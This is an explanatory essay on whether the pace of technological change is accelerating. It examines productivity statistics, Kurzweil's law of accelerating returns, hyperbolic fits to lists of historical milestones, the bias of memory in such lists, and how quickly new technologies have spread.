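# Is the pace of technological change accelerating?

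## What would it mean for technology as a whole to speed up?

Accelerating change is the idea that technology advances faster and faster. Some futurists treat it as a law that covers everything from the first stone tools to machines more intelligent than people. Many economists see nearly the opposite in recent decades. Productivity in rich countries has grown more slowly since about 1970, and each researcher seems to produce less progress than before. Artificial intelligence has intensified the dispute because a technology that does research could change how fast every other technology develops.

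Part of this disagreement is about facts. Part of it comes from people using the word "faster" for different things.

### Levels, growth rates and acceleration

The level of a technology is what it can do at a given date, such as the number of transistors on a chip. Its growth rate is the percentage by which that level rises in a year. Strictly speaking, acceleration is a rise in the growth rate, such as from 2% a year to 3%. An economy that grows by 2% every year for a century is not accelerating in this sense, even though it adds more each year than the year before. Many people would still describe it as accelerating in everyday speech.

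The two usages can give opposite answers. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Economist Impact's *Innovation matters* (2022) notes that GDP growth of 1.0% in the United States in 2020 adds about as much as growth of 4.0% did in 1950, because the economy had quadrupled in between. Growth of 1.2% in 2020 would therefore add more goods and services than growth of 4.0% did in 1950, but would be less than a third as fast in percentage terms.

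Percentages have no units, so one can use them to compare improvements in wheat yields and chip speeds. They also reflect that a fixed gain matters less to people who already have a lot. But progress can be measured in other ways, and some of the arguments about a slowdown depend on using percentages.

### Four shapes of growth

Four hypothetical quantities all start at 1 and reach 2 after 40 years, but each grows by a different rule.

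| Year | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 160 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Exponential | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 10 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Hyperbolic | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | infinite | no value |

The linear quantity gains 0.025 every year. This is 2.5% growth at the start but only 1.25% once the level has doubled, and the percentage keeps falling towards zero. The exponential quantity grows by about 1.75% every year, so it doubles every 40 years.

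Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve that is hard to tell from the exponential for the first 60 years and then bends towards its ceiling. Its yearly increases grow until about year 108, when it is halfway to the ceiling, and then shrink. Its percentage growth rate falls from the start, from about 1.8% a year to 1.3% by year 80. Whether logistic growth speeds up during the first century therefore depends on which of the two is measured.

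Only the hyperbolic quantity accelerates in the strict sense. Its first doubling takes 40 years, the next 20, then 10, then 5, and so on. Each doubling uses up half of the time that remains before year 80, which means that the doubling times add up to exactly 80 years however many of them there are:

40 + 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 80

Hyperbolic growth has an end date because an unlimited number of doublings fits into a limited time. The formula for the level in year *t* is 80 / (80 − *t*). The percentage growth rate rises with the level. It equals the level divided by 80, which is 1.25% a year when the level is 1, 2.5% when it is 2, and 20% when it is 16. The formula becomes infinite in year 80, and mathematicians call such a date a singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a good hyperbolic fit to past data implies that the pattern must break before that date, but it doesn't show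 what will replace it.

In year 20, all four values lie between 1.3 and 1.5, so nobody could tell from noisy data which rule produced them.

### Why nobody measures technology directly

Each row of that table tracks a single measure, but technology as a whole has no such measure. Transistors can be counted and wheat can be weighed, but there is no common physical unit for comparing a better chip with a better vaccine.

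*Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, an essay from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, raises several other difficulties. Inventions that were exciting in the 1960s, such as the computer mouse and the audio cassette, have since lost their shine, so the present always seems richer in novelty. Successive waves of technology are also hard to compare, because there is no obvious common scale for, say, the mechanisation of the late 1800s and information technology. Much progress is in quality, which is hard to measure, such as how much more comfortable a modern car is than a Model T. Effects can also take decades to arrive. Inventors built electric cars a century before the cars found even a modest market.

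### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Economists mostly get round this by looking for technology's effects on output. One measure is labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official figures, illustrates the measure's weakness with two digging firms. One has ten workers, and the other has two workers and an excavator. The second firm's labour productivity is five times as high, but a fair account of efficiency has to include the cost of the excavator.

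Total factor productivity (TFP) does include it. TFP growth is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. The method, known as growth accounting, goes back to the economist Robert Solow in 1957. As the Bureau of Labor Statistics sets it out in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the basic formula is:

TFP growth ≈ output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labour share × labour growth)

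The shares are the fractions of the value of output that go to capital owners and workers, and they add up to 1. Labour growth means growth in hours plus growth in the workforce's skill and experience, which statisticians call labour composition.

Suppose that in some year output grows by 3%, capital by 4%, hours by 1% and labour composition by 0.5%, and that capital's share is 0.4. Then TFP growth is 3 − (0.4 × 4) − (0.6 × 1.5) = 0.5%. Labour productivity grows by about 2%, which is output growth minus growth in hours. TFP accounts for 0.5 points of that 2%, or a quarter. Another 1.2 points come from more capital per hour worked (0.4 × the 3-point gap between capital growth and hours growth), and 0.3 points come from a more skilled workforce (0.6 × 0.5).

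TFP is a leftover, though, so it includes anything the accountants fail to measure elsewhere. Better management, economies of scale and the movement of workers from weak firms to strong ones all raise it. Measured TFP also rises when a backward firm merely copies its rivals, even though no new technology has appeared. Conversely, a new technology that firms buy as equipment can show up as capital growth. TFP growth may also lag behind innovation by two or more decades, according to a view Economist Impact cites.

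These flaws matter less for judging acceleration than one might expect. If statisticians miss the same fraction of progress every year, they get the level wrong but the growth rate right. The error can explain away a slowdown or hide an acceleration only if it changes over time. For example, GDP counts free services such as Wikipedia poorly, but this would distort the trend only if GDP were missing a growing share of value.

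TFP also shows why the choice between steps and percentages matters. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that US TFP since the Second World War has stayed very close to the linear row of the table. If the 1947 level is set to 1, TFP has risen by about 0.025 a year, so its growth rate was 2.5% at first, half that after 40 years and about 1% after 60. They fitted a linear and an exponential rule to data for 1947–1983 and used each to predict 1984–2019. Only the exponential rule overshot badly. The linear rule also forecast better across most of 23 countries, and the exponential rule's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% larger.

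On this account, the productivity slowdown is steady linear growth that people had expected to be exponential. The same data still show a slowdown by the strict definition, because the percentage growth rate fell.

The linear rule, however, holds only for limited periods. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds that the size of the yearly step changed in the late 1600s, in the early 1800s and around 1930. Jones and colleagues estimate that the US step more than tripled between the early twentieth century and 1950, which neither of their rules could have predicted. They also calculate that, in an idealised case with 2% growth and small measurement errors, it would take roughly ten years of data to tell a straight line from an exponential. In the real US series, the evidence was inconclusive until the 1960s, partly because of that jump, so a change of trend can be well under way before statistics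 can confirm it.

### The other yardsticks

Because TFP is so indirect, researchers have tried many alternatives.

| Yardstick | What it captures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDP per person | Nearly everything that people buy and sell | Unpaid work, many gains in quality; also moves with the share of people in work |
| Labour productivity | Output per hour | The difference between new ideas and more equipment |
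| TFP | Output growth beyond what inputs explain | Technology that arrives inside new machines |
| Energy use or computing power | A physical quantity that is easy to count | Efficiency, and the value of what people do with it |
| Progress in single technologies | Improvement in natural units, such as crop yield | Any way to add the fields together |
| Speed of adoption | How soon people take up a new product | How much the product matters |
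| Gaps between milestones | Change over thousands of years or more | Agreement on what counts as a milestone |
| Counts of important inventions | Novelty itself | The worth of recent inventions, still unproven |
| Patents and citations | Individual inventions, with dates | Inventions that firms keep secret |
| New language in patents and papers | Ideas that later authors take up | Recent ideas that nobody has had time to use |
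| Research productivity | Progress per researcher | The pace itself, which can hold steady while its cost rises |

The number of patents depends on whether firms find it worthwhile to apply, even though patents look like the most direct of these measures. According to studies reviewed by Economist Impact, fewer than 10% of the winners of an annual prize for the top 100 innovations had a patent, and firms neither used nor licensed about half of all active patents in Japan. Citations between patents were once a reasonable guide to importance but have become a worse one, because a growing share comes from patents that cite more than 100 others, apparently for legal and strategic reasons.

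Counts of inventions have a subtler bias. When agriculture made up 40% of output, a better plough could transform the whole economy. Today the largest sector, finance, makes up only 22%, so an equally clever invention in any one sector looks smaller. The historian Anton Howes calls this the paradox of progress.

Even within one field, growth can look exponential or linear depending on what is measured. The information scientist Staša Milojević found that the number of papers in physics, astronomy and biomedicine grows exponentially, but the number of distinct scientific phrases in a fixed number of those papers, a rough measure of a field's breadth, grows only linearly. I would not trust an argument that science is exploding if it relied on paper counts alone.

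### An old idea

People have claimed for more than a century that technological change is accelerating. In about 1905 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration and tried to quantify it. The world's coal output, measured as usable power, had doubled roughly every ten years from 1840 to 1900. That is fast exponential growth, but it isn't acceleration unless the doubling time gets shorter. Adams found acceleration by comparing this period with the eighteenth century, for which he assumed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years and more or less admitted that he was guessing.

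Daniel Burnham, the Chicago architect and city planner, told a conference in London in 1910 that knowledge was widening in a "geometric ratio" and that the pace of development had "immensely accelerated" within fifty years. He offered no measure of either and did not distinguish between the two claims, which the table above separates.

The popular image of accelerating technology as a "singularity" came from the mathematician and computing pioneer John von Neumann. His 1955 Fortune article *Can we survive technology* described an "accelerating industrial revolution" that was running out of geographical and political room. After his death, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled in *John von Neumann* (1958) a conversation about ever faster technological progress, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". The wording is Ulam's, and he gave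 no growth rate or date. Besides its mathematical meaning, "singularity" has since come to mean, loosely, a time when technology changes too fast for people to follow.

### The rival answers

The boldest answer today is that technology as a whole is accelerating. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that even the rate of exponential growth grows exponentially. People who agree usually point to very long stretches of history, over which it is hard to deny that change sped up.

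Others think the percentage rate has been roughly steady. Their best evidence comes from single fields such as computing and farming, which have improved at a fairly constant rate for decades, although sustaining that rate has taken more and more researchers. Economist Impact cautiously suggests that innovation may be slowing per person while staying about constant in total.

The case for a slowdown rests mainly on national accounts. US GDP per person grew by an average of about 2.25% a year in the second half of the twentieth century and has grown by about 1.0% a year since. But the economist Dietrich Vollrath attributes at least 0.8 percentage points of that 1.25-point drop to slower growth in the size and skills of the workforce, mostly because of ageing and smaller families, and this has little to do with technology.

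Technology may also have accelerated for a long time and then passed a peak. The physicists Theodore Modis and Jonathan Huebner have each argued that the rate of innovation has stopped rising and begun to fall. Their view is consistent with both the long acceleration and the recent slowdown. It is difficult to test because, as with a logistic curve, the data look much the same until well after the bend as they would if there were no ceiling.

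## Do the gaps between major inventions keep shrinking?

Most of the evidence for acceleration over the very long run comes from lists of inventions and transitions that their authors consider major steps in history. On these lists, hundreds of thousands of years separate the first use of fire from the first burials, but only decades separate the transistor from the Internet. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the best-known explanation of this pattern.

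### Kurzweil's law, step by step

Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so a better computer shortens the work on its successor. Kurzweil thinks the same is true of all technology, and that it was true of biological evolution before that.

As a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, people put more resources into improving it, which raises the growth rate itself.

Any single method runs into limits, so its progress follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve. Kurzweil argues that a new method, or paradigm, takes over when the old one reaches its limits. Computing went from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and kept improving throughout. A series of S-curves can therefore add up to one long exponential.

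But the law doesn't guarantee that a successor will appear. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) objects that a chain of small S-curves can just as well add up to one large S-curve. One of his examples is the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries and stopped because there were none left to find.

Kurzweil also wrote the first two steps as equations, with computing as his example. Let *W* be the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to computing power. This gives

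d*W*/d*t* = *kW*

where *k* is a constant. The solution is exponential growth, so better tools alone produce no acceleration in the strict sense. Acceleration comes in only when Kurzweil adds spending on computing, *N*, which he assumes to grow exponentially too:

d*W*/d*t* = *kNW*

The percentage growth rate is now *kN*, which rises exponentially along with spending. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. (The solution that he printed is wrong. Its exponent rises with the square of time, which would make the growth rate rise only in a straight line. But his assumptions do lead to a double exponential.)

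The model's weak point is *N*. Spending on a technology can outgrow the economy only until it makes up most of the economy, and if spending levels off, the model goes back to ordinary exponential growth. The model also doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find.

### Is it really 20,000 years of progress?

Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2001. If the rate rises smoothly, the total over a century is actually

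10 × (2¹⁰ − 1) / ln 2 ≈ 14,800 years

His figure follows if progress runs throughout each decade at the rate it should reach only at the end. The first decade then counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, and so on up to 10,240 for the tenth. The same shortcut produces his claim that a century's worth of progress would take only 25 calendar years, with 20 years of progress from the first decade, 40 from the second and 40 from the first half of the third.

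| How the rate doubles | Progress in 100 years | Time needed for 100 years of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each decade runs at its starting rate | 10,230 years | 34 years |
| The rate rises smoothly | 14,800 years | 30 years |
| Each decade runs at its final rate | 20,460 years | 25 years |

The error is small compared with the claim. He also estimated that the twentieth century's progress would take about 25 years at the 2001 rate. If the rate had doubled steadily every decade, it would take only 14 years. To get 25, the rate must have doubled about every 18 years on average, which is consistent with his view that the doubling time has been getting shorter.

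A bigger problem is that Kurzweil never defines a "year of progress". If it is a fixed amount, a rate that doubles every decade is exponential growth of about 7% a year, with no acceleration in the strict sense. If it is a fixed percentage gain, the claim is far more extreme, because a growth rate of 2% a year in 2001 would become 64% a year by 2051.

### How to make a list of milestones

One can measure the pace without such a unit by counting milestones and looking at the gaps between them. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* relied partly on a list that Modis had published in 2002. Modis began with 302 dates from 15 timelines, whose sources included the astronomer Carl Sagan, an encyclopaedia and museum displays. He sorted the dates into bins that were wider for earlier periods, looked for clusters, and turned each cluster into one "canonical" milestone. This left 28 milestones,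 from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, both dated 1995.

Modis acknowledges weaknesses in his data. Only Sagan's timeline covered the whole period with dates. The Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer sent one without dates, so Modis filled them in. Another timeline consisted of Modis's own guesses, and one came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

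He doesn't discuss how his bins affect the gaps between milestones. Each bin yields at most one milestone, and the old bins are very wide, so old milestones have to be far apart. One of them combines the Cambrian explosion with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which appeared over more than 200 million years, while the transistor and the Internet, 45 years apart, count as two. Binning dates scattered evenly through time would also tend to produce gaps that shrink towards the present, provided there were enough dates to fill the narrow recent bins.

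Kurzweil's chart of the list shows years before the present along the bottom and years to the next milestone up the side. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor. The points fall close to a straight line, and Kurzweil called the pattern exponential.

### A hyperbola that ends in 2029

It isn't exponential, as Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed. Korotayev, a Russian social scientist, took the list without the Big Bang and divided 1 by each gap to get a rate in milestones per year. He then looked for the formula and end date that fitted best:

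milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*)

Here *t* is the calendar year. Each gap between milestones is about half the time left before 2029. The formula gives about one milestone per century in 1829, when 200 years were left, one per thousand years in the year 29, and one per billion years two billion years ago.

Kurzweil's own remarks also rule out a steady exponential. He wrote in 2001 that a paradigm shift took only a few years, and that around the year 1000 it had taken a century or two. If the rate had always doubled every decade, the figure Kurzweil gave, a shift that took three years in 2001 would have taken about 3,000 years in 1901. The doubling time must have been much longer in the past. Under Korotayev's formula, it was 100 years in 1829 and 14 years in 2001, so Kurzweil's figure was about right for the time when he wrote.

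Whether shrinking gaps count as acceleration in the strict sense depends on how much each milestone adds. If each one multiplies what people can do by a similar factor, more milestones per year mean a higher percentage growth rate. Korotayev cites some evidence that the factors are similar. Alexey Fomin calculated that the world's population grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 between successive milestones on a similar list.

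Korotayev's formula has an R-squared of 0.999, which means it accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the data. However, a very high R-squared is easy to get when the dates run from ten billion years ago to fifty years ago. The R-squared is this high even though the gaps in the list take up anywhere from 34% to 75% of the remaining time. Picking every gap at random between 20% and 80% of the remaining time would still give an R-squared of about 0.995.

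### Two lists, nearly the same formula

Korotayev writes that he had "serious doubts" when he first saw such calculations, and that he still has many complaints about which events the lists include and how they date them. A second list, compiled independently by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, persuaded him. It contains 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev's best fit to Panov's list was about 1.9 / (2027 − *t*), again with an R-squared of 0.999.

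Modis and Panov had no sources in common, and most of Panov's were Russian. Their lists also differ a lot. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. Panov lists several stages of stone toolmaking separately, while Modis includes the first flowering plants and the first orangutan.

This is weaker support than it seems, because two lists can differ in nearly every entry and still give the same formula. The numerator depends mostly on how many milestones an author picks. With twice as many, spaced in the same way, the numerator would have been about 3.5 instead of 2. Modis and Panov happened to make lists of similar length.

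The end date depends almost entirely on the last few gaps. Moving it from 2000 to 2050 hardly changes how well the formula fits a milestone 10,000 years ago. Both men put a milestone at 1950 and the next in the 1990s, which helps explain why both fits end in the late 2020s. Using other methods, Panov calculated 2004 from his list, and Sergey Grinchenko arrived at 1981 in a similar exercise in 2001.

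Korotayev reads the 2029 date as a sign of a turning point, after which the pace of change will slow for the long term, rather than as a forecast of infinitely fast change. He thinks the slowdown has already begun. His reason is that world population followed the same kind of formula for a very long time, then departed from it in the early 1970s, decades before that formula's end date.

If each gap takes up 1/2.054 of the time left, the milestones after 1995 were due in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, and by December 2026 there should be roughly one a year. The more natural count for the years since 2000 is one milestone, AI, which is also Modis's count. To count as separate milestones, the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012, which made neural networks the main method in AI, and the language model GPT-3 in 2020 would each have to be as important as the industrial revolution or the invention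 of agriculture.

### Modis's bell curve

Modis himself thinks that the gaps are about to get longer. To turn his milestones into a forecast, he defines the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all milestones on the list are equally important. It follows that

change = constant / gap to the next milestone

He plotted this "change" against each milestone's position in the sequence instead of its calendar year, and fitted an exponential curve and a bell-shaped one. The bell-shaped curve shows how fast a logistic curve rises at each point, so it climbs like an exponential at first, then peaks and falls. Both curves fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

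| Next milestones after 1995 | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential forecast is mathematically equivalent to Korotayev's hyperbola. When change grows exponentially with each milestone, each gap is a fixed fraction of the one before (a bit less than half, in this case), so the series has an end date. In Modis's version, that date was about 2022.

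Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, checked these forecasts and found that no milestones had appeared in 2008, 2015 or 2018, the years predicted by the exponential trend (his earlier table has 2009 for the first). He took this as confirmation that there was no need to expect a singularity. The missing milestones do count against his exponential curve, but he had warned in 2012 that the date at which it becomes infinite could easily be wrong by more than 20 years. A curve of the same shape that became infinite a little later would have been consistent with the lack of milestones. He was also judging his own forecast, with no fixed rule for what counted as a milestone.

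The logistic forecast also missed. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as the latest milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic curve had suggested and about fifteen years later than the exponential curve had.

For the 2025 paper, Modis considered only human history and started again with 128 dates. They came from Sagan, Boyer, a list he had made with a colleague, and 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and Modis checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two laureates and two other scientists contributed, but each saw a list first and suggested only one or two additions, so their contributions were hardly independent.

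The result was 14 milestones. The table lists the most recent ones. Its dates come from Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, and its two sets of forecasts come from the 2025 paper.

| Milestone | Year | Years to the next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 1513 | 287 |
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars, planes | 1903 | 46 |
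| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | 27–29 (forecast) |
| Perhaps bioengineering, nanotechnology, quantum computing | 2050–2052 (forecast) | 35–40 (forecast) |

By 2025 Modis was calling his quantity "complexity" instead of "change", and he concludes that it is at or near its peak. Yet no gap on his list is longer than the one before it, and the fall after the peak comes entirely from the curve he chose to fit. The main sign of a slowdown is two consecutive gaps of 46 years, after a long period in which each gap was clearly shorter than the last. The gap after those two was much shorter.

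He chose a bell curve by analogy with pouring cream into coffee. The cup is simple to describe before the two mix and again afterwards, and most complex while they swirl together. Perhaps societies go through something similar, but the analogy can't be used to tell how far along they are.

More fundamentally, Modis calculates complexity from the gaps instead of measuring it, so his claim that complexity is peaking only restates his forecast that the gaps will stop shrinking. For example, because AI arrived in 2023 instead of 2033, the gap after the Internet was 28 years instead of 38. That raised the Internet's calculated complexity by more than a third, although nothing about the Internet had changed.

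The assumption that all the milestones are equally important is also a strong one. It treats the first burials and the invention of zero as equal to nuclear energy. Modis defends it by arguing that every milestone reshaped what came after, and he calls his approach a heuristic, not a precise measure. But if he and his sources applied a lower standard to recent events than to ancient ones, the gaps would shrink even if the pace of change stayed the same.

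Modis finds it encouraging that the new curve resembles that of 2002 even though so much of the data has changed. The old list dates *Homo sapiens* to 555,000 years ago and the taming of fire to 325,000 years ago. The new one reverses their order, dating fire to 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* to 300,000 years ago. But if the curve stays nearly the same despite such changes, its shape may depend more on the procedure than on history.

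### Is the pattern only in our memory?

The most serious objection to all these lists is that people remember recent events better than old ones. For example, someone might list great events from 1,000 years ago, 100 years ago, 10 years ago and last year. The gaps are 900, 90 and 9 years. Each gap is 90% of the time between its first event and the present, so on Kurzweil's axes the points lie on a straight line.

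If important inventions had appeared at a steady rate of one a year, the list would have kept about one invention out of 900 from the oldest gap, one out of 90 from the next, and one out of 9 from the latest. If inventions had been ten times as common in the oldest gap, the list could still look the same. The line shows that the list-maker remembers a smaller share of older inventions, and it would be just as straight whether the true pace was rising, steady or falling. A list made the same way in 1800 would have produced a line that pointed to 1800.

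*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, divides the past 40,000 years into intervals, each half as long as the one before, that converge on 2040. Agriculture comes 10,240 years before that date, writing 5,120, the ancient Greeks 2,560, and so on down to personal computers and the World Wide Web at 40. Schmidhuber advises readers to be skeptical of the list because he may have picked events that suited him, since he was born in 1963 and would very much like to see 2040.

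Schmidhuber also imagines a historian in 1525. Printing had reached Europe in about 1444, Columbus crossed the Atlantic 48 years later, and the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the gaps had kept halving, they would have shrunk to zero in 1540. Schmidhuber suggests that people and history books may give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past, so that the period from two to four lifetimes ago gets as much attention as the period from four to eight. Any list of events compiled this way will seem to speed up towards the present.

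Modis plays devil's advocate in the 2012 chapter and raises the same objection to his own work. He recalls someone telling him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and wonders whether anyone will have heard of either in a thousand years. He concedes that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern of his milestones.

Others noticed that the chart seems to place the singularity in the present. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line to the right and found that the singularity should already be imminent, not 40 years away. The technology writer Kevin Kelly generalised this in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on his blog The Technium, arguing that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kelly wrongly describes a straight line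 on two logarithmic axes as exponential growth. But his main point holds, because on such a chart the gap between events shrinks in proportion to their distance from the present, so it must reach zero at the present.

### Replies to the objection

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, calls Drum's extension of the line "utterly invalid". He says that a trend can be extended only along an ordinary time axis, and that the charts were meant to show only that paradigm shifts have sped up. He is right that such a chart cannot supply a date. His own date for the singularity, 2045, rests largely on extrapolating the growth of computer hardware, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. But his reply doesn't address the problem of memory. If recent events are over-represented, the charts don't show that paradigm shifts have sped up either.

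Modis answers his own objection in the 2025 paper. He argues that a few events of the very highest importance will continue to be seen as important, and that people immediately recognised the significance of the Internet and AI. The first claim is plausible for agriculture and writing, but he gives no evidence for it. The second is what one would expect if the objection, that people overrate what is new, were correct. People in 2023 could only guess whether AI belongs on a list that covers 700,000 years.

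His better argument is that his forecasts depend mostly on milestones from the Renaissance onwards. Historians are unlikely to have forgotten anything of major importance from the last 500 years. This weakens the objection, but it leaves him with very little data. His curve has three adjustable numbers, and by his account about six milestones largely determine them.

Korotayev defends the pattern of shrinking gaps on the grounds that two independent lists agree. This rules out one author's quirks as the cause, but not a bias that both authors share, and both were looking back from about 2000. Schmidhuber makes the same point about the historians whose lists Kurzweil used, who were all contemporaries. A proper test would compare lists written in different centuries or apply one fixed standard to every period, as some counts of inventions per head try to do.

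Faulty memory can't fully explain the shrinking gaps. Archaeologists can see from surviving stone tools that the tools changed very little over hundreds of thousands of years. Cities, metalworking and writing from 200,000 years ago would have left traces, and none have been found. The contrast between the Stone Age and the past 10,000 years is therefore real, even if the smooth curve drawn through it is not. But for the period since 1900, Modis's list has only three completed gaps, of 46, 46 and 28 years, between events that he and his contemporaries selected. This is too little evidence to tell whether the pace is still rising.

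## Does each new technology spread faster than the last?

Lists of milestones depend on someone's judgement about which inventions matter. It seems easier to measure how quickly people take up a new product, and by the best-known figures that speed has risen enormously. In a typical version, Interactive Schools' *50 million users*, the telephone took 75 years to reach 50 million users, radio 38, television 13 and the World Wide Web 4. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, had roughly 500 million users a month by mid-2023, according to Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*

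### Where the popular figures come from

Most people who repeat these numbers cite no source. Gisle Hannemyr, in *The Internet as Hyperbole*, collected several hundred examples in January 2001 and traced them to a graph in a 1997 report on online shopping by the bank Morgan Stanley. The graph starts radio in 1922 and shows about 50 million American users in 1960, 38 years later. But that was only 28% of the US population. By Hannemyr's count, 149 million Americans lived in a home with a radio by then.

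The US Department of Commerce took the figures for radio and television from Morgan Stanley in 1998 and added a figure of four years for the Internet. It counted from 1993, when the Mosaic web browser was released, to 1997, when estimates of worldwide use passed 50 million. The radio and television figures covered only the United States.

Later sources changed the numbers. A British newspaper gave them as 37 years, 15 years and "just over three", and a scholarly book added that they were worldwide. A newsletter credited Goldman Sachs with the original 38, 13 and 4 years, but said they were for Asia. A quotation often attributed to Bill Gates gives 34 years for the telephone. An OERu course gives the usual 75 years for the telephone, but as the time to reach 100 million users instead of 50 million. Statista's *Then & Now* gives 22 years for television and 7 for the Internet.

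### A fairer count

Hannemyr made a new count of each technology's American users, starting from the year the technology settled into its lasting form. The starting points were the first telephone switchboard, the first commercial radio station, the start of television production after the Second World War, and the first commercial Internet providers. The last row of the table divides these counts by the US population at the time.

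| | Telephone | Radio | Television | Internet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting year | 1878 | 1920 | 1945 | 1989 |
| Users after 5 years | 0.6 million | 17 million | 16 million | 6.1 million |
| Users after 10 years | 0.9 million | 56 million | 80 million | 79 million |
| Share of population after 10 years | 1.5% | 46% | 48% | 28% |

Only the telephone was slow, taking about 43 years to reach 50 million people. The Internet spread no faster than television when measured by number of people, and more slowly when measured by share of the population. The counts include everyone in a household that had the device, which probably makes the Internet's spread look faster than it was, because fewer members of a household used it.

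But the ranking depends on the starting year. If we count from 1993, as the Department of Commerce did, the Internet moves from last of the three to first. It took six years to reach 28%, while interpolating between the rows suggests that radio and television had reached only about a fifth of Americans after six years.

A fixed target such as 50 million users also gets easier to reach as the population grows. Fifty million people made up about 41% of the US population in 1930 and make up about 15% today.

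The newest entries on these lists also had the advantage of relying on equipment that was already in place. Early telephone users had to pay for a line as well as the instruments, and in 1877 Bell's company charged $20 a year for a pair of telephones that could reach only each other. People could install games such as Candy Crush Saga and Pokémon Go on phones they already owned, over networks that had taken decades to build. Candy Crush Saga gained 100 million users in 15 months, according to OERu's list, and Pokémon Go gained 50 million in 19 days, according to Statista's, but these figures mostly measure how many people already had smartphones.

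Household adoption curves avoid some of these problems, because they show the share of homes that have a product. Caslon Analytics' *Communications Revolutions* lists how long products took to reach 70% of US homes. Electricity took 49 years and the telephone 63, but AM radio took 15 and black-and-white television 10. After that there is no clear trend: the video recorder took 10 years, colour television 20 and the microwave oven 30. The list gives 7 years for the web, which is hard to believe, since only about 28% of Americans lived in a home with Internet access in 1999. On this evidence, adoption sped up mainly in the early twentieth century, when new products no longer needed their own wires to every house.

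### Two centuries of adoption lags

The best evidence on the long-run trend comes from studies of many countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) used data from 1820 to 2003 to estimate adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country.

Often nobody recorded that first use, so they inferred it from later data. In their model, use grows fastest just after a technology arrives, then more slowly. If growth is slowing more sharply in one country than in another, after adjusting for income, the country with the sharper slowdown must have started using the technology more recently. They estimated the general shape of each technology's curve from US data, then looked for the arrival date that best fitted the data for each other country.

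The study dates steam and motor ships from a 1788 patent and estimates that they reached the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959, with lags ranging from 25 to 171 years. It discards about a third of all its estimates, mostly because they implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

Technologies reached countries an average of 47 years after their invention (45 in the version Comin and Hobijn published in 2010), and the median lag was 35 years. The lag shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers or post-war globalisation.

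Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. Fink and colleagues updated it again with data up to 2023 and added mobile networks and green energy. The table shows some of their estimates.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
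| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
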